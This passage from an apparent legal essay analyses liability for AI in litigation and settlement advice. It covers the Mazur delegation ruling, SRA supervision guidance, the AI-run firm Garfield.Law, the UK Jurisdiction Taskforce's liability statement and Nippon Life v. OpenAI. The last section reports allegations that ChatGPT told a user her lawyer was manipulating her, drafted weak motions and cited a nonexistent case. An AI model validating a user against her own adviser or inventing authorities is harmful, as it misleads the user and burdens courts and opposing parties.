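These rulings also give limited guidance on settlement advice. The lawyers lost because they had not looked up cases that anyone could look up. There is no similar way to check a valuation like Emily Roberts's $133,000, and Rule 11 does not cover settlement advice. The reasoning on supervision applies more easily to settlements, because the duty to supervise covers all of a lawyer's work. A partner who approves settlements based on recommendations from software he does not understand is in much the same position as Fleming.

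But somebody would have to notice the error. In *Cassata*, *Wadsworth* and *Leiske*, the other side found the errors and had good reason to report them. If software values Roberts's claim too low, the other side is the insurer, which saves money by keeping quiet.

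## Delegating litigation in England: the Mazur judgment and the Garfield firm

American judges usually decide who was responsible for a court paper after something has gone wrong with it. English law also controls who may run a court case. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales decided how much of that work a solicitor can delegate to an unlicensed person. The case concerned human staff, but the same question arises when a solicitor delegates to software. The ruling covers formal steps in court but largely excludes settlement advice.

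### What "conduct of litigation" covers

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities, including the *conduct of litigation*, for people authorised by a regulator and some exempt groups. The Act defines the conduct of litigation as issuing proceedings before a court in England and Wales, commencing, prosecuting and defending them, and performing "ancillary functions" such as entering an appearance. It is a crime to carry on a reserved activity without entitlement, punishable by up to two years in prison, unless the person did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they were committing an offence. People may conduct their own cases because the Act exempts the parties.

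Legal advice is not a reserved activity. An official summary of the Court of Appeal's judgment in *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026) lists seven kinds of work that probably fall outside the conduct of litigation, including advising on court proceedings, writing to the opponent and everything done before a claim begins. The parties broadly agreed on the list, so the judges did not have to test it.

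Therefore, if Emily Roberts lived in Leeds, neither an adviser nor a software company would need a solicitor's licence to tell her to accept an offer. Other rules might still apply. Claims management, which includes advising claimants, can require authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority unless a lawyer in the same organisation directs and supervises the work.

### The claim against Mazur and Stuart

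Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart refused to pay fees of more than £50,000 to their former solicitors, Charles Russell Speechlys. The firm hired Goldsmith Bowers Solicitors to recover the money. Peter Middleton, "Head of Commercial Litigation" at Goldsmith Bowers, drafted the claim form, submitted it through the court's online system and served the later papers. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, discovered that he had no practising certificate. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, had allowed Goldsmith Bowers to employ him under supervision.

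Robert Ashall, a solicitor and director at Goldsmith Bowers, said that he had conduct of the case and that Middleton was supporting him. The two spoke regularly about individual cases and met monthly to review Middleton's work. Ashall added that staff without authorisation routinely issued claims in commercial debt recovery.

The SRA itself was unsure of the law. In December 2024 it wrote that the firm's authorisation covered its employees, and a judge relied on that letter to let the claim proceed. When Mazur and Stuart appealed to the High Court, the SRA abandoned that reading and agreed with the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, that employees needed their own authorisation.

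In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon accepted their argument. He held that an unauthorised employee could support a solicitor who was conducting litigation, but could not conduct it under a solicitor's supervision. He did not decide whether Middleton had supported or conducted the litigation. The ruling still caused alarm, because many debt recovery firms, injury firms and law centres relied on supervised staff. Law centres, which are charities giving free legal advice, could have up to five caseworkers per solicitor. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives (CILEX) appealed because most of its 17,500 lawyers are not authorised to conduct litigation.

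### The Court of Appeal's answer

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. Sir Colin Birss, who wrote the judgment, interpreted "conduct of litigation" as the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and "carry on" as directing and controlling those tasks and taking responsibility for them. An unauthorised employee can therefore perform any of the tasks for a solicitor, as long as the solicitor remains the person carrying on the litigation.

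Birss relied partly on history. Solicitors had delegated this work to clerks since Victorian times, the courts had recognised the practice by 1883, and he found no sign that Parliament meant to end it in 2007.

The harder question was how much control the solicitor must keep. The Law Society first argued that a solicitor had to approve the papers in every case before anyone issued them. That rule would have been clear, but Birss noted that it made many solicitors potential criminals. The SRA then conceded that in some work, such as simple debt claims, a firm with rigorous systems could start cases without a solicitor knowing about each one beforehand, and the Law Society adopted the same position.

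Birss went further and held that the Act does not require the degree of prior approval they wanted. Some work needs approval before each step, but for routine work it may be enough for the solicitor to hold regular meetings and read a sample of the files. He left the details to the regulators.

According to LexisNexis (2026), Lady Justice Andrews warned that, after the judgment, there is still an offence where an unauthorised person is in reality running the case, rather than acting on an authorised person's behalf.

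A solicitor who delegates a task remains formally responsible for it and keeps their duties to the client and the court. This responsibility is broader than under the ABA's supervision rule, which does not hold partners responsible for a colleague's breach they did not know about. Had Lenden Webb practised in England, he would soon have realised that an order about his colleague's brief concerned him too.

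### The SRA's guidance on supervision

The SRA issued new guidance in June 2026, expanding it from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. Solicitors can delegate task by task or through a standard process, which they may build into a case management system. Either way, the SRA's *Effective supervision* says solicitors must be able to show that they directed the progress of any matter. A standard process must refer unusual issues to the supervisor, and firms should record the reasons for its design. *Lawyers Covered* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm RPC, advises firms with many unqualified staff per solicitor to review their arrangements as a priority, particularly in injury, debt and bulk consumer work.

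In one of the SRA's fictional case studies, six paralegals used a detailed template to advise clients on leases from one housing developer. The developer changed its standard terms, but the firm did not update the template, and the paralegals did not realise they also had to read the leases. Their supervising partner never sampled the advice. The error lasted more than five years, and the firm was fined £15,000. Software can fail in the same way, working well when a firm introduces it and later giving every client the same outdated answer.

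The guidance contains very little about AI itself. Firms must give AI outputs "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement", and an authorised individual must keep ultimate responsibility. The guidance does not specify how many outputs firms must read or when a solicitor must approve one in advance.

In August, the SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). It points out that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors remain accountable however they prepared the work. Supervisors may also be in breach if a junior colleague puts false citations before a court without adequate review. The notice mostly covers false citations and leaks of confidential information, and gives no specific guidance on predictions or settlement figures.

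### When software chooses the next step

Software is not a person, so it cannot be an unauthorised person or commit the offence. A solicitor who reads, corrects and files a claim form drafted by AI is clearly conducting the litigation. The case is difficult when an agentic system decides to issue a claim, drafts the form and files it while a solicitor glances at a dashboard once a week.

*Mazur* suggests that some automation of this kind is lawful. If a solicitor may check only a sample of a clerk's routine debt claims, it would be odd to require the same solicitor to approve every automated one. But a clerk can notice when something looks strange and ask about it. The SRA's approach depends on unusual issues reaching the supervisor, and software can refer only the issues it detects as unusual.

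Sampling also catches some errors much better than others. Suppose a system mishandles 2% of its files by overlooking part-payments. A solicitor who reads 20 files at random has a 67% chance of seeing no error (0.98²⁰), and one who reads 100 still has a 13% chance. But the outdated lease template was wrong for everyone using the new terms, so checking one of those files against its lease would have exposed the error. Software has an advantage over a team of clerks here because its rare errors often share a cause, so a firm that finds one may be able to search for the rest.

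Delegating strategy is more of a problem, because the SRA says it may take action where an unauthorised person is, in practice, making substantive decisions about a case or determining its strategy. Vendors are building agentic tools to do some of this work. If a solicitor lets such a tool choose the strategy and approves its choices without reading them, it is hard to say that the solicitor directs and controls the litigation.

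It is less clear who would then be carrying it on, and the Act does not settle the question. It may be the company that operates the software, since a company is a legal person, or it may be nobody. If it is nobody, the offence would have no obvious offender, although the SRA could still discipline the solicitor for poor supervision.

On the Court of Appeal's reasoning, a company whose AI agent files and serves claims for consumers may be closer to committing an offence than one that sells the same agent to solicitors. The court distinguished two earlier cases, *Ndole* and *Baxter*, in which unauthorised people had acted for parties without lawyers. Such parties can run their own cases but cannot delegate them.

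### Whether the lawyer becomes a fuse

Akber Datoo, co-chair of the Law Society's Technology and Law Committee, compares the lawyer to a fuse, which is there to fail when the system is under strain but does not direct the current. Datoo argues that legal work is now spread across paralegals, outside providers and AI systems, while the law still assigns responsibility to one person named on the document. If software picks the next procedural step, writes the pleading and triggers filing with only nominal review, the named lawyer may be "merely absorbing responsibility for a process driven elsewhere."

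This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, but Datoo puts more emphasis on the arrangement being deliberate. Datoo thinks clients who want cheap automated work with a professional's name on it should recognise that they are allocating liability to that professional. Datoo does not oppose AI, and proposes giving lawyers enough understanding, time and authority to challenge what a system produces.

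Comparing the solicitor to a fuse makes the arrangement look slightly better than it is, because a fuse prevents further damage by cutting the current, while a solicitor who takes the blame afterwards has prevented none.

There is a good argument that the rule exists to make one person answerable. A client cannot be expected to work out whether a paralegal, a model or a bad template caused an error. The client can much more easily complain about one solicitor, who has insurance and could lose their licence. That solicitor also has a strong reason to test the software before using it, and can refuse to use it at all. Victorian solicitors answered for papers their clerks had prepared, and it would be strange to excuse modern solicitors because they chose to use a machine instead.

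This argument is convincing when the solicitor chose the system and can change it. It is weaker for a junior solicitor whose firm has assigned them 500 automated files. *Mazur* partly meets Datoo's concern, because a solicitor with only nominal control fails the court's test. Both sides can therefore agree that nominal control is not enough, and much of what remains is the practical question of whether anyone would notice it.

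Mazur and Stuart could find out that Middleton had no practising certificate. If the name on the claim belongs to a qualified solicitor who approves everything unread, an opponent has no similar record to check. The SRA can punish poor supervision even where no client has suffered direct harm, but in both of its fictional cases that end in a fine, it investigated only after complaints. Datoo asked for practical examples of how much AI work to review, when to sign it off and what records to keep. The June guidance gives such examples for human staff but not for AI.

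### Garfield's automated debt claims

The SRA had already approved a firm that depends on the answer, Garfield.Law, in May 2025. It was the first firm the SRA licensed to provide legal services through AI. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded it to recover business debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) says the firm acts only for claimants. Prices start at £2 for what the Law Gazette calls a "polite chaser" letter.

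A caterer who is owed £4,000 for a company's summer party can upload the contract and the unpaid invoice to Garfield's website. The system writes to the company and, if the company does not pay, can draft the claim form and responses to any defence. It can also draft settlement letters. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes the system as handling correspondence and guiding users through each step, and Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law* says this continues up to trial.

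When the SRA authorised the firm, it said the system would take a step only with the client's approval, so the caterer would have to agree before Garfield sent a letter or issued her claim. According to *Garfield.Law* in The Legal AI Index, a third-party directory, the AI does not propose case law because the risk of invented cases is high. This restriction is sensible and has little downside in a dispute about an unpaid invoice, which seldom depends on precedent.

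Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* reports that the SRA also said named solicitors would be accountable for the firm's standards. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration, and shows that the firm's licence covers the conduct of litigation. Young reportedly planned to check every output at first and move to sampling as the firm grew. That plan fits *Mazur* well, although he made it before the Court of Appeal approved sampling for routine work.

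Like other law firms that are companies, Garfield must carry at least £3 million of professional indemnity insurance for any one claim. That is ample for a claim by one caterer, but it might not be enough for a fault repeated across hundreds of files, because insurers can sometimes treat related claims as one.

In June 2026 Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* (2026) covered Garfield's first reported court victory. One win is weak evidence of how well the system works, since many small debt claims are strong to begin with. By Garfield's own count, given in Slaughter and May's article, it had started more than 600 claims and "recovered or resolved" more than £500,000 after just over a year. That is very roughly £800 per claim, although some of the claims were presumably unfinished. The totals do not show how many claims failed or needed a solicitor's corrections.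 Garfield started only about a dozen claims a week, few enough for one solicitor to read most of the papers. Young will find it harder to supervise the work if the firm becomes ten times larger.

### What the Garfield model solves

Garfield removes one of the divisions that made responsibility hard to trace in Roberts's case. The company that runs the tool is also the law firm, so it has the client's file and the system's record across other files. The firm cannot blame a separate vendor and leave the caterer to pursue it. The firm may have its own dispute with the supplier of the underlying language model, but that need not concern her.

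The division can arise again when other law firms offer Garfield's service under their own names, which the product allows. A client might then deal with one firm's solicitor while another firm's system prepares the claim, and the two firms would need to agree in advance who supervises what. This may not affect many people for now, because Young told Legal Futures (*Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*) that 60% of the law firms using Garfield were chasing their own unpaid bills.

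The other safeguards work largely because small debts are simple. They would be much weaker in an injury settlement like Roberts's:

| Safeguard | Small debt claim | Contested injury settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Client approval | The client knows what she supplied and whether she was paid | The client decides, but may have no idea whether the offer is fair |
| Checking outputs | A solicitor can compare the draft with the contract and invoice | A solicitor can check the inputs, but there is no correct value to compare with the figure |
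| Solicitor's supervision | Sampling may be enough | The solicitor probably needs to consider each offer |
| Insurance | The sum at stake is small and easy to calculate | The loss may be large and hard to prove |

The boundary is already a little blurred, because Garfield can draft settlement letters. If the company offers the caterer £3,000 immediately, she needs to know how likely she is to win the full £4,000 she invoiced, and whether the company will still be able to pay by then. But she probably knows the customer, and at worst she gives up £1,000. Roberts could lose far more, and she has no invoice to establish what her nerve damage is worth.

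The law would not stop Garfield from advising on larger settlements, since such advice is not a reserved activity. But as a regulated firm, it would have to supervise the advice. The SRA expects closer supervision where work requires more judgment or an error could cause serious harm with little chance of redress, and both are true of advice that leads to a signed settlement.

The closest example in the guidance is a fictional firm that handles low-value injury claims from road accidents. One solicitor oversees three legal executives and five paralegals, who draft letters to medical experts and summarise the reports. The solicitor alone decides whether each report is adequate and whether it helps or harms the claim. The solicitor also reviews average settlements across the team, but could not tell from an average if everyone was settling for 20% too little.

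A similar division could work for AI. The software would gather the records, find comparable cases and propose a range, and a solicitor would form a separate view before advising the client. That would keep a person in real control of the advice, but the solicitor's time would cost far more than £2.

Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reported that Garfield might move next into small housing disrepair claims. These would be a useful intermediate test. A tenant with a damp flat may want compensation for months of discomfort as well as repairs, so the claim has no fixed value, but the sums are small enough that a bad settlement would rarely be ruinous.

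## The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement on liability for AI harms

The SRA can fine a solicitor for poor supervision, but a client who settled for too little has to sue for compensation. English courts do not yet appear to have applied negligence law to an AI failure. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published the 130-page *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, which explains how it expects the courts to do so. Many of its examples are medical, but one concerns a lawyer's estimate of a client's chances, so the statement is relevant to settlement advice as well as court filings.

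### Who wrote the statement and how much it counts

The taskforce is an industry-led body backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales. It is part of the LawtechUK programme, which lists six barristers as the statement's drafters, including Matthew Lavy, who led the team. LawtechUK also lists eight experts who advised them.

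The statement is not law. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes its disclaimer that it is not legal advice and should not be relied on in any specific case. Judges may still follow it. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the taskforce says English judges directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. A judge deciding an AI case will probably read this statement early on because there are so few earlier cases to consult.

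There is some reason for caution, because the taskforce has an interest in finding that English law is already clear. It exists to promote English law, and its chair argued in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026) that commercial parties will choose legal systems that are clear about AI. Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters deliberately gave no opinion on what the law should be. But he has also said that AI harms do not require a new liability regime, which is at least partly such an opinion.

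The statement covers private claims over unintended harm. Whittaker, one of the eight experts, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it leaves out data protection, intellectual property and the use of AI by public authorities. It defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous", meaning roughly that nobody fixed its outputs in advance. A valuation model trained on past cases probably fits this definition, but Colossus probably does not, because people wrote its rules by hand. The taskforce mostly applies ordinary law, which covers a solicitor who relies on either, so the difference matters little.

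### Vicarious liability and non-delegable duties

English law does not treat AI as a person, so nobody can sue it. The taskforce concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for it either. An employer is vicariously liable when an employee commits a wrong, and software cannot commit one. The employer is still liable when an employee uses software carelessly.

Oddly, this rule may let a law firm narrow its liability by replacing an associate's judgment with software, though this is an inference from the rule and not one of the taskforce's examples. The baker with the faulty oven accepted $150,000 for a claim worth $300,000 because his lawyer's tool put his chance of winning at 25% instead of 45%. If an associate had carelessly made that mistake, the firm would be vicariously liable even if its partners had done nothing wrong. But if the software made the mistake and the associate used it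 sensibly, no employee was careless and the firm would not be vicariously liable.

*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, an article in the Osgoode Hall Law Journal, addresses the worry that nobody will be able to trace harm caused by an unpredictable algorithm to a person's wrongful act. The taskforce's partial answer is the *non-delegable duty*, which it added after consulting on a draft. In its example, a National Health Service trust buys a diagnostic tool with a defect that harms a patient, and the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that the trust could be liable even after taking all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. It could then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

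Such duties are rare. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces their modern form to *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which the UK Supreme Court set out when someone who outsources an essential part of their role stays liable for the contractor's negligence. This rule does not cover a tool that fails even though its developer was also careful, because the trust then has no contractor's negligence to answer for.

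The usual examples of institutions that owe these duties are hospitals, schools, prisons and care homes, not law firms. But a law firm normally promises in its contract with the client to use reasonable skill and care, and it cannot ordinarily keep that promise just by handing the work to somebody else. The firm has not promised to be right, so if it chose a good tool and checked the result properly, it has probably done what it promised, even though the 25% was wrong. The baker's case therefore depends largely on what counts as careful use of the tool.

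### Using AI carelessly

Professionals must act as a reasonable body of their profession would. The taskforce thinks a lawyer is likely to breach this duty by using AI on client work without proper due diligence, particularly if the system is new or its provider untested. Lawyers should also make sure the system has been tested for the task, understand it well enough to explain it to the client in broad terms, and oversee its output, which may include looking for errors and biases.

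*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes the example closest to settlement advice, in which a lawyer uses AI to analyse a claim's prospects of success without telling the client. The taskforce considers this a likely breach of duty, though telling the client would not excuse careless work. Its view on disclosure is closer to the ABA's than to California's, where a lawyer need only consider disclosure.

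A breach of this kind is fairly easy to prove but may not lead to compensation. The baker would have to show that he would have acted differently had he known about the software, and many clients would have followed the solicitor's advice anyway.

Oversight of an estimate is harder to define. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the draft recognised that AI outputs can be difficult to predict or explain. It suggested that a court might accept in some cases that a professional can reasonably do only so much checking, and decide in others that the professional should not have used AI at all. Both arguments are available in the baker's case because nobody has a correct settlement value to check the estimate against. His solicitor would say that nobody could have done more than compare the precedents and consider the chances independently, while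 the baker would say that a number nobody can check is a poor basis for giving up half a claim.

The court would look to professional guidance and expert evidence, but the SRA has published little on predictions. It would help the solicitor a good deal if most competent litigators used the tool in the same way, but English courts can reject a common practice that does not stand up to logical analysis. They might do so if the whole profession relied on a tool whose error rates it had never seen.

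### Failing to use AI

The taskforce also thinks a professional could be negligent for *not* using AI. Mills & Reeve list its three examples:

- a radiologist who does without an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours
- an auditor who does not use AI to look for fraud among a very large number of similar transactions
- a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts who fails to advise a client to consider AI for reviewing large volumes of documents

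Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026) report in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms* that Vos predicted claims of this kind in a speech in March 2024. The taskforce reasons that AI is a tool and that professionals have always had to choose their tools competently. A&O Shearman accept this but ask why the choice should not be left to the professional where several tools would do. They take the radiologist example to suggest that liability will mostly arise where the choice could greatly affect the outcome.

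The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents claimants' lawyers, was also doubtful. Its response to the draft, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), called the radiologist example potentially too simple, because a new medical technology becomes the required standard only after large studies show its benefit and authoritative bodies recommend it. A doctor who works without cutting-edge equipment is therefore unlikely to be negligent.

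By that test, a solicitor who ignores settlement prediction software is safe from liability for now. The answer would be different if the solicitor ignored Ed Walters's imaginary program, which is right 100% of the time. No real tool has such a record, because lawyers cannot check settlement estimates by sampling. No professional body appears to recommend using one either.

The solicitor the taskforce describes is at fault only for failing to advise the client to *consider* a tool, which is a much less demanding standard. In a large commercial claim with plenty of similar past cases, a solicitor may soon have to mention that valuation software exists, what it costs and how little anyone knows about its accuracy. The client could reasonably decline to use it. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that some clients will prefer to give up a possible benefit of AI to avoid a risk.

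### Proving what caused the loss

A claimant normally has to prove that the loss would not have happened *but for* the defendant's breach. The taskforce expects this test to work in most AI cases and considers the difficulties no worse than in other fields. It distinguishes two reasons why proof might fail.

Sometimes evidence is missing because nobody kept it. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the Court of Appeal held that where a defendant's breach has made something hard to prove, a judge should treat the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The taskforce suggests a court might do the same where a developer should have recorded certain inputs, or a professional should have written down a decision about whether an output was reliable. A firm that threw away the baker's estimate and the list of documents behind it could therefore be worse off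 than one that kept them. Experts may also fill gaps by running the system again with other inputs.

In other cases, nobody can establish what caused the harm. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), scientists could not determine which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, so the House of Lords held that it was enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. Courts have so far applied this exception only to personal injury. The taskforce thinks courts might approach causation differently when an AI system is opaque, though this is among its more speculative suggestions.

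The final statement also discusses *material contribution to damage*, for cases in which several wrongdoers each contribute to one harm. Its example is two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI, that together push a river's pollution over a threshold. Suppose instead that three plants each release 50 units of waste into a river where fish die at 100. Any two plants are enough to kill the fish, so each can truthfully say that the fish would have died without its waste. The but-for test would therefore let all three escape liability, which material contribution prevents. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court recently endorsed the principle in general terms, and that the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude it from AI cases.

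The taskforce's example is about pollution, but the same pattern could occur in a settlement. Suppose the baker's solicitors carelessly leave out an engineer's report, an outside expert carelessly understates the defect, and the vendor carelessly mislabels past oven cases. Each mistake lowers the baker's estimated chance of winning by ten percentage points. A $150,000 settlement looks better than trial only if his chance is below about 26%.

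| Mistakes made | Estimated chance | Estimated value | Does he take $150,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | $300,000 | No |
| Any one | 35% | $220,000 | No |
| Any two | 25% | $140,000 | Yes |
| All three | 15% | $60,000 | Yes |

Each wrongdoer can say that the baker would have settled anyway, and together these arguments dilute responsibility. Material contribution is English law's best answer to this problem, but a court would have to extend a principle used mainly for industrial disease and clinical negligence to a financial loss that came about through the client's own decision. The baker would still have to show that each defendant owed him a duty.

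A claimant's own carelessness, known as *contributory negligence*, can reduce the damages but not eliminate them. The taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. It thinks commercial users are more likely than others to have their damages reduced, for instance because they ignored a system's warnings. The baker runs a business, but he did not use the tool, and a court would be reluctant to blame him for trusting his solicitor. If he had kept the engineer's report to himself and the judge found him 20% to blame, an award of $150,000 would fall to $120,000.

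### Who would pay for the baker's low settlement

The rules in what follows are the taskforce's, while their application to the baker is not.

An associate who forgot to upload the engineer's report was careless in the ordinary way, and using software doesn't change that. If the associate uploaded everything but the tool was bad at oven cases, it is less clear that the associate was negligent, because due diligence and testing are usually the firm's job. The taskforce judges a failure to use AI against the standard of a professional of comparable rank. If courts judge careless use the same way, a junior who followed the firm's training on an approved tool may not have been negligent. Civil law would then treat that junior better than Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone suggests.

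The supervising partner is not vicariously liable for the associate, because the firm is the employer. A partner who approved the settlement without asking where the 25% came from may have failed in oversight, but that mainly gives the baker another reason to sue the firm, not the partner personally. In *Cassata*, the New York judge fined the associate and the partner separately. An English negligence claim would probably have been against their insured employer for the conduct of both, leaving the SRA to deal with them as individuals.

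The firm is therefore liable in most versions of this example. It is responsible for its staff's carelessness and for its own failure to investigate or test the tool. It has a good defence only if everyone involved was careful, in which case the baker bears the loss.

The vendor's position is harder to predict. In the taskforce's radiology example, the developer of a scan-reading tool may owe patients a duty if it should have known that errors were likely, hard for radiologists to spot and harmful. Errors in settlement estimates arguably meet all three conditions. But the baker's loss is financial, not physical, and the draft said that a duty to prevent financial loss requires one party to have *assumed responsibility* to the other. It helps the baker that the vendor knows exactly what its estimates are for. Regular updates might help him too, since the taskforce thinks a developer who has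 released updates to address risks is more likely to have assumed a duty. But the vendor dealt with the firm, not with him, and probably described its product as an aid for lawyers who would use their own judgment. On balance, his claim against the vendor looks weak.

The vendor would probably not escape liability by arguing that the software acted on its own. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce thinks developers or deployers are highly likely to be liable for a system's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. It compares AI to a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually excuse a careless adult. This view considerably narrows Matthias's responsibility gap, because a developer need not have foreseen the particular mistake, and anyone who sells valuations can foresee that some will be badly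 wrong.

The developer of the underlying language model is the least likely to pay. The taskforce thinks such companies will rarely be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. Legal use is becoming hard to call unforeseeable, since Vos said that litigants put their problems to chatbots before they consult a lawyer. But a developer's ability to foresee that use does not by itself mean it has assumed responsibility for a stranger's settlement.

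The firm may want to recover some of its loss from the vendor. The 1978 Act allows a contribution only from someone who is also liable to the injured person for the same damage. The NHS trust's claim against the developer may well meet this condition, because a developer can owe a patient a duty over physical harm. If the vendor owed the baker nothing, his solicitors would have no contribution claim and would have to rely on their contract with the vendor.

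### Whether claimants need easier proof

In March 2026, before the final statement appeared, the Law Society's chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the Law Gazette that it needed to be easier to prove in law what had caused an AI harm and who should pay. In July the Society's vice-president, Brett Dixon, welcomed the final statement for its clarity about professionals. But the statement describes existing law, so it cannot make causation or liability easier to prove, as Jeffery had wanted.

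Lavy acknowledged that consultation had raised two "liability gaps". Someone may be harmed even though using AI was reasonable and nobody was negligent, or may be unable to prove causation. He thought the causation gap more theoretical than real, since courts had found ways to resolve hard cases before. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers was less confident, arguing that uncertainty about causation would make these claims so risky that injured people would struggle to find a lawyer. Its members act for claimants and it was commenting on the draft, but its point also applies well to the baker. He already has to prove what he and the oven maker's insurer would have done, and few lawyers would want to argue about how a model works internally as well.

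Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed with the taskforce more directly in September, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found the law "patchy and confused" and objected that powerful developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. This objection is weaker for a large law firm, which chose the tool and has insurance, than for a firm of two solicitors that could neither test a valuation model nor negotiate the vendor's terms.

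The European Union had considered making claims easier to prove. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans to drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It formally withdrew the proposal in October. Vos says the EU is relying instead on its new Product Liability Directive, which extends liability without fault to software. That directive does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help a client who had settled for too little.

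The abandoned directive would not have helped much either, even if it had applied in England. Its preamble excluded harm that follows from a human assessment where the AI only supplied information or advice, reasoning that the human's decision is then no harder to trace than usual. A solicitor who reads an estimate and recommends a settlement closely fits that description. The presumption was also meant to connect a defendant's fault with the AI's output, so it might have helped to show why the tool gave an estimate of 25%, but not that the baker would have refused the offer or that the insurer would have raised it.

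## Vendor liability: Nippon Life v. OpenAI, contract terms and insurance

Under English law, a client who settled for too little on an AI's recommendation would probably have a weak claim against the company that built the software. No American court appears to have decided such a claim. The closest pending case is *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI*, in which an insurer is suing over the help ChatGPT gave a woman who regretted her settlement. The case concerns legal advice and court filings after the settlement, not advice on what her claim was worth.

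### How Graciela Dela Torre tried to undo her settlement

Dela Torre had long-term disability insurance from Nippon through her employer, Nippon Express USA. She filed a claim in 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. Nippon paid benefits until November 2021, when it decided that she no longer met the policy's definition of disabled. She sued, and they settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her an agreed sum, she gave up all claims connected with the policy, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice, meaning she could not bring it again.

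Most of what is known about the next two years comes from the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Its claims are allegations by a party seeking money. On 3 January 2025, Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement had resulted from errors and missing documents. Probst disagreed and told her the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly answered that he was, and that his reply was meant to manipulate her emotionally. She dismissed her lawyers and asked the chatbot how to reopen the case.

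ChatGPT allegedly suggested Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court set aside a final judgment in limited circumstances. This was the right rule to consider, but the argument ChatGPT drafted fit it poorly. It relied on a part of the rule that covers misconduct by the opposing party, even though the claim was that her own lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page.

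The court denied Dela Torre's motion in February 2025. The complaint quotes the order: "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". The judge also held that the settlement was valid and enforceable. These findings concern her settlement, not OpenAI's responsibility.

According to Nippon, she filed 21 further motions, a subpoena and eight notices in the closed case. She also filed a second lawsuit, against two other companies, and added Nippon to it in March 2025. By the time Nippon sued OpenAI, she had filed 44 motions and similar papers in the second lawsuit. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a decision that does not exist.

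Nippon's evidence that ChatGPT wrote all these papers is partly stylistic, including the small scales-of-justice icons that appear in both Dela Torre's filings and ChatGPT's answers. Nippon also asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, and it described the imaginary case with the same citation. Dela Torre told a court that ChatGPT was designed to help people like her, so the parties are more likely to dispute how much it wrote than whether she used it.

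### Nippon's three claims

Nippon wants $300,000 for its legal costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from practising law in Illinois.

| Claim | What Nippon has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tortious interference with a contract | OpenAI knew of the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it, without justification | She wanted to reopen the case before she consulted ChatGPT |
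| Abuse of process | She misused court procedures for an ulterior purpose, and OpenAI knowingly helped | OpenAI had no obvious wish to harass Nippon |
| Unlicensed practice of law | OpenAI gave legal advice and drafted court papers without a licence | The state wrote the statute with unlicensed people in mind |

The dates in the complaint weaken the first claim. Dela Torre told Probst on 3 January that she wanted to challenge the settlement, and by Nippon's account she began using ChatGPT for legal help around 7 January. ChatGPT may have encouraged her, but it did not give her the idea. Nippon is more persuasive about the volume of filings, because a person with no legal training and injured hands would have struggled to produce so many alone.

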